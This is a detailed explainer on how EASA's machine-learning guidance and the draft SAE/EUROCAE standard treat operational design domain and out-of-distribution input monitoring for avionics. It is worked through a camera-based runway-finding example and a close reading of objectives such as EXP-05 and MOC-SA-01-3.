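# Operational design domain monitoring for machine-learning avionics in EASA and SAE/EUROCAE guidance

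## The documents, their legal force and the terms they use

Operational design domain monitoring means checking, while an aircraft is in operation, whether a machine-learned function is receiving the kind of input it was designed for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, wants this check in systems that contain machine learning. It expects the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) to declare the conditions the function is designed for, show that it works in them, and give the system a way to detect when it is outside them. EASA has developed this approach in three issues of a concept paper, the first from 2021, and one package of draft rules. None of these documents is binding law as of December 2026.

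Suppose a camera in the nose of a small aeroplane feeds a neural network. For each image, the network returns the pixel positions of the runway's four corners and a score between 0 and 1 for whether a runway is in view. Ordinary software uses the corner positions to calculate the deviation from the approach path, which the pilot sees on a display. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper includes a similar visual landing guidance system among its use cases, from a project with the company Daedalean AG.

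The engineers designed this camera function for daylight approaches to paved runways with visible markings and trained the network on images of such approaches. One January morning, snow covers the runway. A freshly ploughed road beside it is now the longest dark strip with straight pale edges in the picture. The network puts its four corners on the road and returns a score of 0.99.

### Why the score can stay high

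A neural network is a fixed chain of arithmetic. It takes in a grid of pixel values and gives out numbers, and it will do this for any grid of the right size, including a picture of a hangar wall. The score comes out of the same chain. In a common design the last layer produces one number for "runway" and one for "background", and a function called softmax squeezes the two into values that add up to one:

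p(runway) = e^r / (e^r + e^b)

Here r and b are the two raw numbers. If r exceeds b by 5, the score is 0.993. The formula does not compare the image with the training images, so a high score means only that r is well above b. The corner positions give even less warning, because they are plain coordinates with no score unless the designers add one.

Training does not fix this. In supervised learning, the most relevant kind here, a cost function measures the gap between the model's output and the correct label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to shrink that gap. These adjustments are based only on the labelled examples, so the trained model's response to a snowed-in runway is an unintended side effect. The score often drops on a strange image, but training does not guarantee that it will.

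### Why tracing the code does not settle the matter

Engineers guard against unintended behaviour in conventional avionics software through a discipline known in aviation as development assurance. They write requirements for the system, break them down into requirements for the software, and write code to meet those. They then trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement that explains it. A reviewer can question any code that has no requirement behind it.

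With the runway finder, a reviewer can still trace the code that multiplies and adds, but that code is short and shows almost nothing about what the function will do. The behaviour depends on the parameters, perhaps millions of them, which the learning algorithm set. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "do not report a road as a runway", and no reviewer can find a wrong parameter by reading through them. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, said that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of such a system. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), goes further and calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems.

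EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which it defines as all the planned, systematic activities that give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise sufficiently to data it was not trained on, and be sufficiently robust. Much of the scrutiny moves from the code to whether the data is correct, complete and representative of the conditions the aircraft will meet.

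That last question cannot be answered until someone has written the conditions down. The latest draft of the concept paper apparently makes this explicit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post that walks through the draft's opening chapters, EASA there describes the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who cannot link an output to a requirement can at least establish that the output arose inside the boundaries the applicant declared and tested. This substitute works only if someone or something detects when the aircraft crosses those boundaries, which is the function of the domain monitor.

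### The domain and the component it belongs to

EASA splits the declared conditions into two layers. The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions, including geography and weather, under which the whole AI-based system should work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the learned component. For the runway finder, the OD might cover daylight approaches to certain airports in a certain aircraft type. The ODD would add conditions that affect the neural network but that a pilot seldom thinks about, such as the sun's height above the horizon or the width of the runway in pixels.

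EASA defines the OD because aviation has always recorded operating conditions less formally than a learned system needs. It adds the ODD because the level of detail that suits a whole system is too coarse for choosing training data. The ODD is both the framework for collecting and preparing the data and the reference for monitoring inputs in operation, so an error in it affects both. If the engineers forget to include snow, for example, the training set will probably lack snow, and a monitor that checks only the listed conditions will not check for it.

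EASA calls the learned component an AI/ML constituent. It is a bounded collection of hardware or software items that together support one function of a subsystem. At least one of these items contains a learned model, and the rest are conventional items that prepare its input and process its output. In the runway finder, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales the image, the network, and the code that turns corners into a deviation. The boundary matters for the monitor because the ODD belongs to the constituent and the OD to the system around it. The industry draft uses the term "machine learning constituent", and Proposed Issue 03, according to the blog, uses "AI constituent".

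An out-of-distribution (OoD) input is unlike the data on which the model was trained, whether or not it breaks a limit declared in the ODD. An input can be both OoD and outside the ODD, or only one of the two. Suppose the ODD requires visibility of at least 5,000 metres. An image taken at 4,900 metres is outside the ODD but looks almost exactly like thousands of training images. Now suppose a row of greenhouses with long white roofs has been built next to the runway threshold. Every ODD parameter is in range, but no training image contained anything similar. A monitor that reads visibility from a sensor would detect the first case and miss the second, while one that compares images with the training set might do the reverse.

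### Objectives and means of compliance

In the concept papers, EASA writes its expectations as objectives, which are numbered statements of what the applicant should achieve. Under CO-04 in Issue 02, a typical objective, the applicant should define and document a concept of operations, a description of how people will use the system and who does what. This description should focus on the OD and on specific limitations and assumptions. Many objectives have an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), EASA's provisional description of how an applicant could meet the objective. The MOC for CO-04 lists the contents of the concept of operations, including the end users (the pilots, controllers or others who work with the system), their tasks, the operational scenarios and the operating limits.

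The word "anticipated" is accurate, because EASA supplies these means only "where practicable" and expects to complete them using research, industry standards and discussions in certification projects. The research includes MLEAP, an EU-funded project on how to show that a model generalises and is robust, and that its data are complete and representative.

The objectives in EASA's concept paper, including those on monitoring, leave much of the engineering open and do not give applicants a method to copy. DLR's *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes EASA's guidance as limited on how to turn system-level operating assumptions into the evidence that learning assurance requires. It names the definition of the OD and ODD, and the traceability between them and the network, as a key remaining challenge.

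### AI level and assurance level

Which objectives apply, and how strictly, depends on two separate ratings. One is the AI level, which describes how the work and the authority divide between the system and the end user. EASA uses six levels in Issue 02:

| AI level | What the system contributes | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full |
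| 1B | Support for decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Directed decisions and automatic actions: the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Supervised automatic decisions and actions: the system takes some decisions in relative independence, and the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded automatic decisions and actions: the user can override selected ones when safety or security requires it | Limited, upon alerting |
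| 3B | Automatic decisions and actions without supervision | Not applicable |

A runway finder that only draws guidance on a display seems to belong at Level 1A. If it also advises the pilot to land or go around, it supports a decision and moves to 1B. If it makes that choice itself at decision height and the autopilot carries it out, but the pilot can still overrule it, the level is 2A. EASA uses a nearly identical case to mark the boundary. The rating is static and follows the system's highest capability, even if crews rarely use it. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. EASA has more recently added a Level 0 below these, for AI that processes information with no direct contact with an end user and no link to decision-making.

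The other rating is the assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be according to how bad a failure could be. For airborne equipment it is the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Ground systems for air traffic management have similar scales. The two ratings are independent, so even a display rated 1A can need a high assurance level if an error could mislead a pilot into flying into the ground.

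Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept only AI/ML constituents with no item at DAL A or B, because experience with supervised learning is limited and some means of compliance for the most critical applications do not exist yet. For unsupervised learning, where the data carry no labels, it will accept only level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up, but for now they should not do this inside an AI/ML constituent. Issue 02 therefore appears to rule out a runway finder that could by itself cause a fatal accident, but not one that gives the pilot an additional check in clear weather.

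EASA may soon loosen this. The blog post on Proposed Issue 03 describes a "net safety benefit" that could reduce the required assurance level by one for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would judge each case. Proposed Issue 03 is still a draft.

### The EASA documents in order

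EASA published Issue 01 of the concept paper in December 2021 under the title *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. It covered only systems that assist a human and ran to 174 pages in EASA's edition. EASA wanted to give applicants an early view of what it might expect of them. It had worked on the paper for about a year and a half, including a ten-week public consultation between April and June 2021.

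Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024, at 283 pages. According to EASA (2024), it refined the Level 1 guidance and extended it to Level 2, where the system can take decisions automatically under human oversight. The technical scope stayed narrow, covering supervised learning in some depth and a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, but not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA also limits the guidance to models whose parameters are frozen at approval. This makes monitoring easier, because the model will not change in service unless the applicant changes it, but it also means the model will not adapt if its operating conditions change.

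EASA took the first step towards rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It has two parts, an explanatory note and the proposed text, which has the code DS.AI. AIN, a trade publication, reported a three-month consultation in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA's comment tool shows a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after the opening, so the agency seems to have extended it.

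EASA released the newest document, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says it completes the technical scope of the agency's AI roadmap. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason over an explicit base of knowledge). Comments were due by 12 August 2026, and EASA foresees no further concept paper under the current roadmap.

None of the expected successors seems to have arrived. On 5 December 2026, EASA's page still listed the third issue as "Proposed". *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the NPA and that a second proposal was still to come. EASA had planned that second NPA for 2026, but since September there has been no public sign of it or of a decision on the first.

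### What binds an applicant

A concept paper is not law. In Issue 02, EASA writes that the document "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and that nothing in it guarantees eventual approval. An applicant could in principle ignore it and argue from the existing airworthiness rules alone.

EASA can refer to the paper's material in a Certification Review Item (CRI), a document that records how the agency and one applicant will handle a matter the ordinary rules do not settle. A CRI for the runway finder might include the objectives on the OD, the ODD and monitoring. The applicant would then have to address them to get approval, whatever their status elsewhere. A CRI belongs to one project, so the next applicant may face a somewhat different set of objectives. It makes sense for the applicant to settle with EASA which objectives will apply before building the monitor.

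An NPA, by contrast, is draft regulatory material. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* explains that the agency collects views on such drafts before it issues Opinions and Decisions. An Opinion goes to the European Commission, which can turn it into binding regulation. EASA itself issues the technical material below that level, by Decision. DS.AI belongs to this technical material and would consist of detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance (ways of meeting a rule that EASA has agreed in advance to accept) and guidance material to explain them.

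The terms of reference for the rulemaking task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks. The first two produce the general framework and the generic means of compliance. The other two adapt the rules of the separate aviation domains, including Regulation No 748/2012 on initial airworthiness, under which new avionics functions are approved. The second NPA is meant to cover this adaptation. If EASA adopted DS.AI first, the developer of the runway finder would probably still have to wait for the text that ties DS.AI to aircraft certification.

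EASA is making rules, and making them now, partly because of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements reach aviation through its own rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2 for the domains that Article 108 covers. Issue 02 came out five months before the Act entered into force and could refer only to the Commission's proposal. However, the terms of reference name Issue 02 as the basis for the rulemaking, so its vocabulary and objectives are likely to carry over into the rules in some form. It is also the most recent concept paper that EASA has finished.

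A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International (group G-34) and the European organisation EUROCAE (group WG-114), is drafting an industry counterpart to EASA's guidance. The document, ED-324/ARP6983, is a process standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes the committee among the partners whose work feeds EASA's guidance. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will use the standard, among other sources, to complete the anticipated means of compliance.

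## What EASA requires of an input monitor and how the wording reads

Three parts of EASA's 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) cover the detection of unsuitable inputs. In the part on requirements, objective DA-02 covers what the applicant should write down about monitoring. In the part on explainability, EXP-05 covers checking inputs, and EXP-06 and EXP-07 cover outputs and confidence. In the part on safety assessment, MOC-SA-01-3 is an anticipated means of compliance for data from outside the declared domain. All five would fit on about a page. Small differences in their wording matter because the developer of the runway finder has to design a monitor from them, and an assessor has to judge whether it is good enough.

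### The five provisions

DA-02 applies earliest in a project. The applicant should capture a minimum set of requirements for the AI/ML constituent. Among the operational ones, EASA lists monitoring of the ODD and of the constituent's performance, along with recording data and detecting OoD inputs. Capturing a requirement means writing it down with a unique identifier so that engineers can later check the finished product against it. An applicant can therefore satisfy DA-02 before any monitor exists. EASA gives no anticipated MOC or sample requirement for this objective. A requirement for the runway finder might be that the monitor shall flag the image within two seconds when snow covers more than half of the runway. The applicant would have to choose both figures and then validate the requirement under DA-07.

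Under EXP-05, the central provision, the applicant should give the system "the ability to monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries". EASA adds in brackets that this applies "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", and describes the boundaries as those "in which the AI/ML constituent performance is guaranteed". EXP-05 has no anticipated MOC either.

EXP-06 and EXP-07 concern the constituent's outputs. Under EXP-06, the system should be able to monitor that its outputs are "within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries". The objective has no anticipated MOC, and it is not obvious how to meet it. Performance usually means closeness to the right answer, and in flight the runway finder has no labelled answer to compare with. The system could check that the four corners form a plausible runway shape, or that the deviation has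 not jumped between two images, but those checks test plausibility rather than accuracy.

EXP-07 depends on EXP-04, under which the system should indicate how much confidence its output deserves, based on measurements or on a quantification of uncertainty. Under EXP-07, the system should then be able to monitor that outputs are "within the specified operational level of confidence". The anticipated MOC for EXP-07 is rather unhelpful. It states that the system should compute a level of confidence in its outputs and include it in explanations as needed, which is a way to meet EXP-04 but leaves out the monitoring. Almost the same sentence appeared in EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01, 2021), under an objective on indicating the reliability of an output. EASA apparently carried it over to the new objective.

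Neither output check can replace the check on inputs. If the applicant uses the network's score as the measure of confidence, the ploughed road on the snowy morning passes EXP-07. Its outline resembles a runway's, so the corners may well pass a plausibility check too.

MOC-SA-01-3 falls under objective SA-01, in which the applicant performs a safety assessment that addresses the peculiarities of machine learning. EASA explains that the constituent may receive data from outside its ODD, or even outside the system's OD, because of sensor failures, a shift in the OD or other causes. One of the three mitigations it lists is to establish monitoring capabilities "to detect that the input data is outside" the ODD or the OD. The other two are functions that keep the behaviour as intended, or the operation safe, when that happens.

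EASA says that monitoring the boundaries could be relatively simple for low-dimensional inputs such as tabular data, and much more complicated for images, video or language. The runway finder falls into the more complicated category. For this category, EASA suggests one technique that "could be envisaged", an OoD discriminator, which judges whether an input resembles the training data, and refers to its earlier work with Daedalean.

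MOC-SA-01-3 is a means of compliance, so an applicant may propose another way to meet SA-01, though it would be hard to do so without detection. EASA writes that "these means or a combination of them are expected to be necessary". Read literally, the "or" allows a fallback function without a monitor, but this would work only for a protection that runs all the time, such as a permanent limit on how far the guidance can move. A fallback that takes effect when data is outside the ODD needs something to detect this.

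Of the five provisions, only MOC-SA-01-3 covers the OD as well as the ODD. Suppose, for example, that the OD of the runway finder lists 40 airports, and the pilot flies an approach to one that is not on the list. If its runway looks ordinary, every parameter that describes the image may be in range. A monitor designed to meet only EXP-05 might not react, but a simple comparison of the aircraft's position with the list would catch the error.

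### What "ability to monitor" leaves to the applicant

Two monitors for the camera function could both give the system an ability to monitor its inputs. One calculates the average brightness of the image every ten seconds and compares it with two limits. The other examines every image with a separate detector that the applicant has tested on thousands of snow-covered, flooded and half-built runways. The brightness check covers so little of the ODD that an assessor would surely object, but EXP-05 contains no figure to support the objection.

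The most obvious omissions are a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Both are needed because a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would detect every departure from the ODD. Delay also matters. On a three-degree approach at 70 knots, a small aeroplane descends almost 2 metres a second. If the monitor takes ten seconds to react, the aeroplane loses about 60 feet, nearly a third of the height remaining at a decision height of 200 feet.

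EXP-05 also contains nothing on independence. If the monitor uses the same camera as the network, a smear on the lens may degrade both. If it uses the network's internal values, an image that causes an error in the network may also cause one in the monitor. In Issue 01, EASA did say that safety requirements might include independence from the constituent for a related device, a safety net that monitors the constituent's output and hands over to a traditional backup. Under Issue 02, a safety assessment should still produce independence requirements, so an assessor can demand them on that basis, but not by citing EXP-05.

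Leaving the figures out is defensible because EASA wrote Issue 02 for all of aviation. Its use cases include corrosion inspections and air traffic tools as well as cockpit functions, and no single detection rate would suit them all, since the right rate depends on the hazard. Suppose the safety assessment for the runway finder allows one undetected false runway in 100,000 approaches. If one approach in 100 falls outside the ODD, and the network produces a plausible false runway on one in ten of those, then one approach in 1,000 has a false runway. The monitor may miss at most one in 100 of these. If the assessment allowed ten times as many undetected false runways, the monitor could miss one in ten.

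The drawback is that two applicants with similar functions may agree different figures with EASA, and neither can know in advance what will be enough. This makes DA-02 more important than it looks, because under it the applicant turns the result of such a calculation into a written requirement. The applicant can settle the method in its plan for learning assurance. According to the MOC for DA-01, the planning objective, this plan should address every objective in the chapter that contains EXP-05 and detail the proposed means of compliance. Where EASA has supplied none, the applicant has to write its own in the plan, and the assessor can challenge it before anyone builds the monitor.

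EASA also leaves open where the monitor belongs, which affects the assurance level it can have. EASA lists ODD monitoring among the requirements for the AI/ML constituent in DA-02 but assigns it to the AI-based system as a whole in EXP-05. EASA will not initially accept a constituent that contains an item at DAL A or B, so a monitor that needs level B under the safety assessment could not be inside the constituent, even if it were ordinary code. That limit would not apply outside the constituent. EASA also allows different AI/ML constituents in one system to have different assurance levels, so a learned monitor could be a second constituent with its own level, though still not A or B.

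### Range and distribution

A system can check whether a single input is within a range. If the ODD requires the sun to be between 5 and 60 degrees above the horizon, the system can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and the aircraft's position and compare it with those limits. A distribution describes how often values occur across many inputs, so a single landing approach cannot depart from it.

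Suppose the applicant assumed that the sun would be below 15 degrees on one approach in ten, and chose the training and test images accordingly. An operator in Finland then buys the aircraft, and in late winter the sun is that low on half of its approaches. Each of these approaches is within the declared range, so none of them alone is strong evidence of a shift. But if the one-in-ten assumption still held, the chance of ten or more such approaches out of 20 would be about 7 in a million, so the 20 approaches together are strong evidence.

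This calculation works only if the 20 approaches are roughly independent. A camera that takes ten images a second will record 1,200 in a two-minute approach, but they all show the sun at practically the same height, so they count as one observation. The check therefore has to accumulate data over several flights and perhaps several aircraft. EXP-05 specifies no sample size, period or statistical test for it.

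"Distribution" can also have a narrower meaning, which does apply to one image. In this sense, used in "out-of-distribution", an image is outside the distribution if it lies in a region with no training data. For example, a low sun, a wet runway and a westerly approach may each be common in the training data but never occur together, where they would fill the picture with glare. An image that combines all three has every parameter in range but is still out of distribution, and a monitor could flag it as soon as it arrived.

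EASA uses the word in both senses. The OoD discriminator in MOC-SA-01-3 judges inputs one by one. A few paragraphs after EXP-05, EASA gives an example of what applicants can do with recorded data, and uses the word to mean drift in the distribution of inputs compared with the initial ODD assumptions. An applicant who addresses only one sense could find that the assessor meant the other. It is probably safer to cover both and to state in the plan which part of the system handles each.

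Under both meanings, the applicant must have declared something to compare with. DA-03, the objective on defining the ODD, covers its parameters, and the notes cover their ranges and dependencies but not their distributions. If the declared ODD for the runway finder contains only minimum and maximum values, the applicant has no reference for half of EXP-05.

### "Guaranteed" performance

The word "guaranteed" in EXP-05 promises more than the rest of Issue 02 can support. In the safety assessment, EASA writes only that the constituent will perform at the "expected" level when its input is within the ODD. Where the assessment needs numbers, performance metrics should provide a conservative estimate of how probable each failure mode is. One suggested method starts from the error on the data used in development (E_in) and adds an allowance for how much worse the model does on new data, the generalisation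 gap:

E_out ≈ E_in + generalisation gap

E_out is the error to expect in operation. If the runway finder misplaces the corners in 1% of the development images and the gap is 0.5 percentage points, the estimate of E_out is 1.5%. EASA noted in Issue 01 that such errors are averages and that the applicant should account for this. It also acknowledged in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging.

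The estimate that the applicant gave EASA holds only for the mixture of conditions behind it. Suppose the network fails on 12% of approaches with a low sun and on 0.33% of the others. If one approach in ten has a low sun, the average failure rate is still 1.5%. For the Finnish operator, with a low sun on half of its approaches, the average rises to about 6.2%, even though the network has not changed and every input is within its range. This is probably the best reason to include "distribution" in EXP-05, since a range check alone would not show that the estimate no longer applies.

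The word "guaranteed" seems to be left over from earlier wording. In Issue 01, EASA defined learning assurance partly as providing sufficient generalisation and robustness "guarantees", and wrote that these are given in the frame of the ODD. In the corresponding passages of Issue 02, EASA wrote that trained models should have sufficient "capabilities" and that learning assurance "aims at ensuring" the intended function. EASA seems to have softened the language around EXP-05 without changing the objective. An assessor who takes "guaranteed" literally would have to reject every neural network, because statistical tests cannot guarantee the result on a given image. A workable interpretation is that the applicant has demonstrated a stated level of performance, with a stated confidence, for a stated mixture of conditions.

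### ODD monitoring and OoD detection

EASA lists ODD monitoring and the detection of OoD inputs as separate items in DA-02, but mentions only the ODD in EXP-05. A monitor that compares a list of parameters with their limits would let through the image with the new greenhouses, and the applicant could argue that EXP-05 requires nothing more.

The placement of the bracketed cross-references in DA-02 adds to the uncertainty. ODD and performance monitoring come first, followed by a reference to the section with EXP-05 to EXP-08. OoD detection and data recording come next, followed by a reference to the section on recording. EASA probably inserted OoD detection as a new item without much thought for the brackets, but the placement could also mean that OoD detection serves the analysis of recorded data and does not have to work in flight, which would be odd. Whichever reading is right, neither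 EXP-05 nor EXP-09 (the main recording objective) mentions OoD inputs.

In MOC-SA-01-3, however, EASA offers an OoD discriminator as a technique for monitoring the limits of the ODD when inputs are images. This merges the two items in DA-02, because it uses resemblance to the training data in place of ODD parameters that nobody can measure directly. This approximation can work, but the discriminator would accept the image taken just below the minimum visibility. The DA-02 list therefore seems the better basis for a design, with separate requirements for declared limits and unfamiliar inputs.

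EASA's wording also shifts between conditions and inputs. In the paragraph that introduces EXP-05, EASA describes the aim as monitoring whether the "operating conditions" remain within the ODD, but the objective itself concerns the system's "inputs". Snow on the runway, for example, is an operating condition that the input, a grid of pixels, does not record directly. If the aircraft has no other source of information about the runway surface, the monitor must infer the snow from the same image that causes the network to make errors. An applicant might satisfy the objective with checks on pixel values, such as brightness and contrast, without achieving EASA's aim of monitoring operating conditions.

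The two wordings also differ slightly in logic. Under EXP-05, the system checks that inputs are within the boundaries, while under MOC-SA-01-3 it detects that they are outside. If the monitor cannot decide on an image, the EXP-05 wording would favour an alarm, because nothing has shown that the image is inside, whereas the MOC-SA-01-3 wording would favour no alarm, because nothing has shown that it is outside. EASA probably did not intend this difference, but the applicant has to choose a default, and with camera images there may be many undecided cases.

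### Whether the monitor has to work in flight

EXP-05 appears under the heading "Development & post-ops AI explainability". EASA says this kind of explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. A separate section covers operational explainability for pilots, and EASA calls the result of ODD monitoring a "possible contributor" to it. EXP-05 does not mention time, so someone could argue that it allows a monitor that analyses the day's images overnight and reports in the morning.

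Other provisions make this hard to accept for the runway finder. In the text that leads to MOC-SA-01-3, EASA writes that when data falls outside the ODD, the system or the constituent will need to "take over the function of the model" and deliver an output that ensures safe operation. For the runway finder, this takeover can only happen during the approach. EASA also expects monitoring combined with alerting when data is outside the OD. The safety assessment therefore supports a real-time monitor more strongly than EXP-05 does.

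The need for an immediate reaction may vary with the hazard. A nightly check could be reasonable for a learned tool that sorts photographs of corrosion for a mechanic who looks at all of them anyway, since the safety assessment may not require an immediate reaction. The same check would be useless for a runway finder that is the pilot's main guidance in poor visibility, yet EXP-05 has the same wording for both.

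The part of EXP-05 on distribution is suited to slower analysis. Issue 02 mentions detecting model drift on recorded data as good practice, and it makes the applicant responsible for evaluating drift as part of a continuous safety assessment. It would be sensible for the aircraft to check each image and for an office on the ground to check the pattern across flights. Under EXP-05, however, "the AI-based system" should have the monitoring ability, and it is less clear whether the office counts as part of that system.

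EASA anticipates that the guidance on development and post-operation explainability will be necessary at all AI levels from 1 to 3, with objectives that vary mainly with criticality. A display rated 1A may therefore need an input monitor, even though it leaves every decision to the pilot.

### What changed between Issue 01 and Issue 02

EXP-14 in Issue 01 was the predecessor of EXP-05. In it, EASA wrote that the system's inputs "should be monitored to be within the operational boundaries" of guaranteed performance and that "deviations should be indicated to the relevant users and end users". EXP-15 was the equivalent for outputs. EASA placed both under operational explainability, alongside objectives on crew procedures and timely information about unsafe operating conditions.

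EASA made the objective more precise by changing "operational boundaries" to "specified ODD boundaries" and adding range and distribution. It also gave the applicant the task of designing the ability to monitor, whereas EXP-14 had not identified who should do the monitoring. The new version is weaker in another respect. Under EXP-14, inputs "should be monitored", but the new version requires only an "ability to monitor". An operator that switched the function off would contradict the old wording but perhaps not the new one.

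The objective on inputs no longer includes the duty to indicate deviations. Issue 02 covers alerting elsewhere, so this does not mean EASA thinks the pilot can remain uninformed. But an applicant who works through the objectives one at a time will no longer find a reminder about alerting in the monitoring objective. This change and the move to a different heading also created the doubt about real-time use. Nobody could have read EXP-14 as allowing a nightly check, because it concerned telling the pilot.

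The move clarifies which systems are covered. In its general remarks on operational explainability in Issue 01, EASA wrote that a Level 1A system needed no explainability mechanisms beyond the existing human-factors rules, so a developer of a simple display could have concluded that EXP-14 did not apply to them. The guidance under the new heading is expected to apply at every AI level.

The largest addition is in the safety assessment. Under Issue 01, the applicant should "analyse and mitigate" the effect of data from outside the ODD, but the document listed no means of detecting such data. In Issue 02, EASA expanded this into MOC-SA-01-3, which lists monitoring first. EASA also added OoD detection to DA-02. It created EXP-07 because Issue 01 called for an indication of reliability but not for a check against a specified level. Issue 02 also introduced a separate OD. Issue 01 referred only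 to the ODD, so a monitor built to it had one set of boundaries to check.

The objective numbers also changed, which can cause mistakes in compliance documents. In Issue 01, EXP-05 to EXP-07 are objectives on whether end users need explanations, how clear those explanations should be and what they should contain. A supplier that certifies compliance with "EXP-05" needs to state which issue it means.

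### The 2025 proposal and Proposed Issue 03

EASA's public statements show that NPA 2025-07 continues to address the subject, but in general terms. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on what the proposal means for aviation training, EASA says the proposals address behaviour "when exposed to data outside the intended operational domain", along with uncertainty and changes in performance over time. Organisations "will be required" to define the operational domain of each AI system, set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

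"Required" is firmer than the "should" of the concept papers, as one would expect of draft regulatory material. It is less clear what must be detected. "Detect deviations" comes directly after performance indicators, so it may refer to a decline in results over months of service, which would be closer to EXP-06 than to EXP-05. EASA's remarks leave open whether the runway finder would need to check each image and whether range and distribution remain criteria.

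EASA would keep Issue 02's initial limit on criticality and its exclusion of models that continue learning in operation. Because the model cannot learn in operation, the applicant has to detect changes such as an unusual winter and introduce an updated model through a controlled process.

In the Halldale article, the regulatory affairs team at CAE, a training company, describes the requirements as high-level and independent of technology. If that is right, the natural place for the missing detail, such as a detection method or a performance figure, would be the accompanying acceptable means of compliance. EASA also intends the rulemaking to amend the related certification specifications, so the text that eventually applies to an aircraft function may differ from the general text.

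The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that AI-based systems may stop giving answers at the limits of the ODD, or may invent one without telling the user. A system that stops answering on approach is a nuisance, but the pilot notices it. On the snowy morning the system invents an answer, and a monitor helps the pilot only if its result reaches the cockpit. EXP-14 explicitly included this link between the monitor and the cockpit.

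EASA's announcements of Proposed Issue 03 describe additions to the scope but give no wording for input monitoring. EASA says the draft extends to advanced automation, where the human end user may be remote or absent during the operation. A warning can be enough when a pilot on board can look out of the window and go around, but with nobody there, detection has to trigger an automatic response. The monitor's errors then have direct consequences, so one would expect EASA to require more of it than an "ability". It is unclear from the announcements whether the draft does so.

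The paper that EASA presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 gives some idea of the agency's current emphasis. EASA describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that, before discussing detailed approval routes, authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This question leaves the applicant to propose the answer, much as EXP-05 does.

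### The provisions of Issue 02 in summary

| Provision | What it demands | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Written requirements for ODD monitoring, performance monitoring, OoD detection and data recording | What the requirements should contain, and how OoD detection relates to ODD monitoring |
| EXP-05 | A system able to check its inputs against the ODD boundaries, in range and distribution | Detection and false-alarm rates, delay, independence, the sample needed to judge a distribution, and whether the check takes place in flight |
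| EXP-06 | A system able to check its outputs against performance boundaries | What to compare the outputs with when the right answer is unknown |
| EXP-07 | A system able to check its outputs against a specified level of confidence | The level itself, and how closely the stated confidence must match actual correctness |
| MOC-SA-01-3, on detection | Monitoring capabilities that detect data outside the ODD or the OD | Whether another of the listed means could replace detection, how to monitor images reliably, and any performance figure |

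## What the draft SAE/EUROCAE standard covers

EASA has not provided a means of compliance for EXP-05, its main objective on checking inputs, and it expects industry standards to help fill such gaps. The most relevant standard is a joint document, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It is still a draft, and neither body has published it openly. Slides, conference papers and announcements give a fair idea of its structure but contain very little about monitoring.

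### The committee and its two reports

SAE International and EUROCAE publish technical standards that aviation authorities often accept as ways to meet their rules. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked as one committee since June 2019, with members from industry, authorities and universities. Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales chair the EUROCAE group. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the committee wants authorities to recognise its standard as a means of compliance, so applicants can use it to demonstrate the safety of AI-based systems.

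The committee has spent years working toward agreement. At its 24th plenary meeting, held in Brazil in December 2023, about 40 members in the room and more than 100 online worked through draft 5B (SAE Update, 2024). By August 2025 the committee had reached draft 7. The document's title has also changed. An entry on the European standards portal StandICT.eu, *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, lists it as AS6983, a process standard for products "implementing AI". The committee's more recent title refers only to machine learning, which describes the contents better.

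The committee has finished two reports. SAE issued the first, the statement of concerns AIR6988/ER-022, on 30 April 2021. According to the catalogue entry for SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee assessed whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems suit machine learning, and outlined what a new standard would need.

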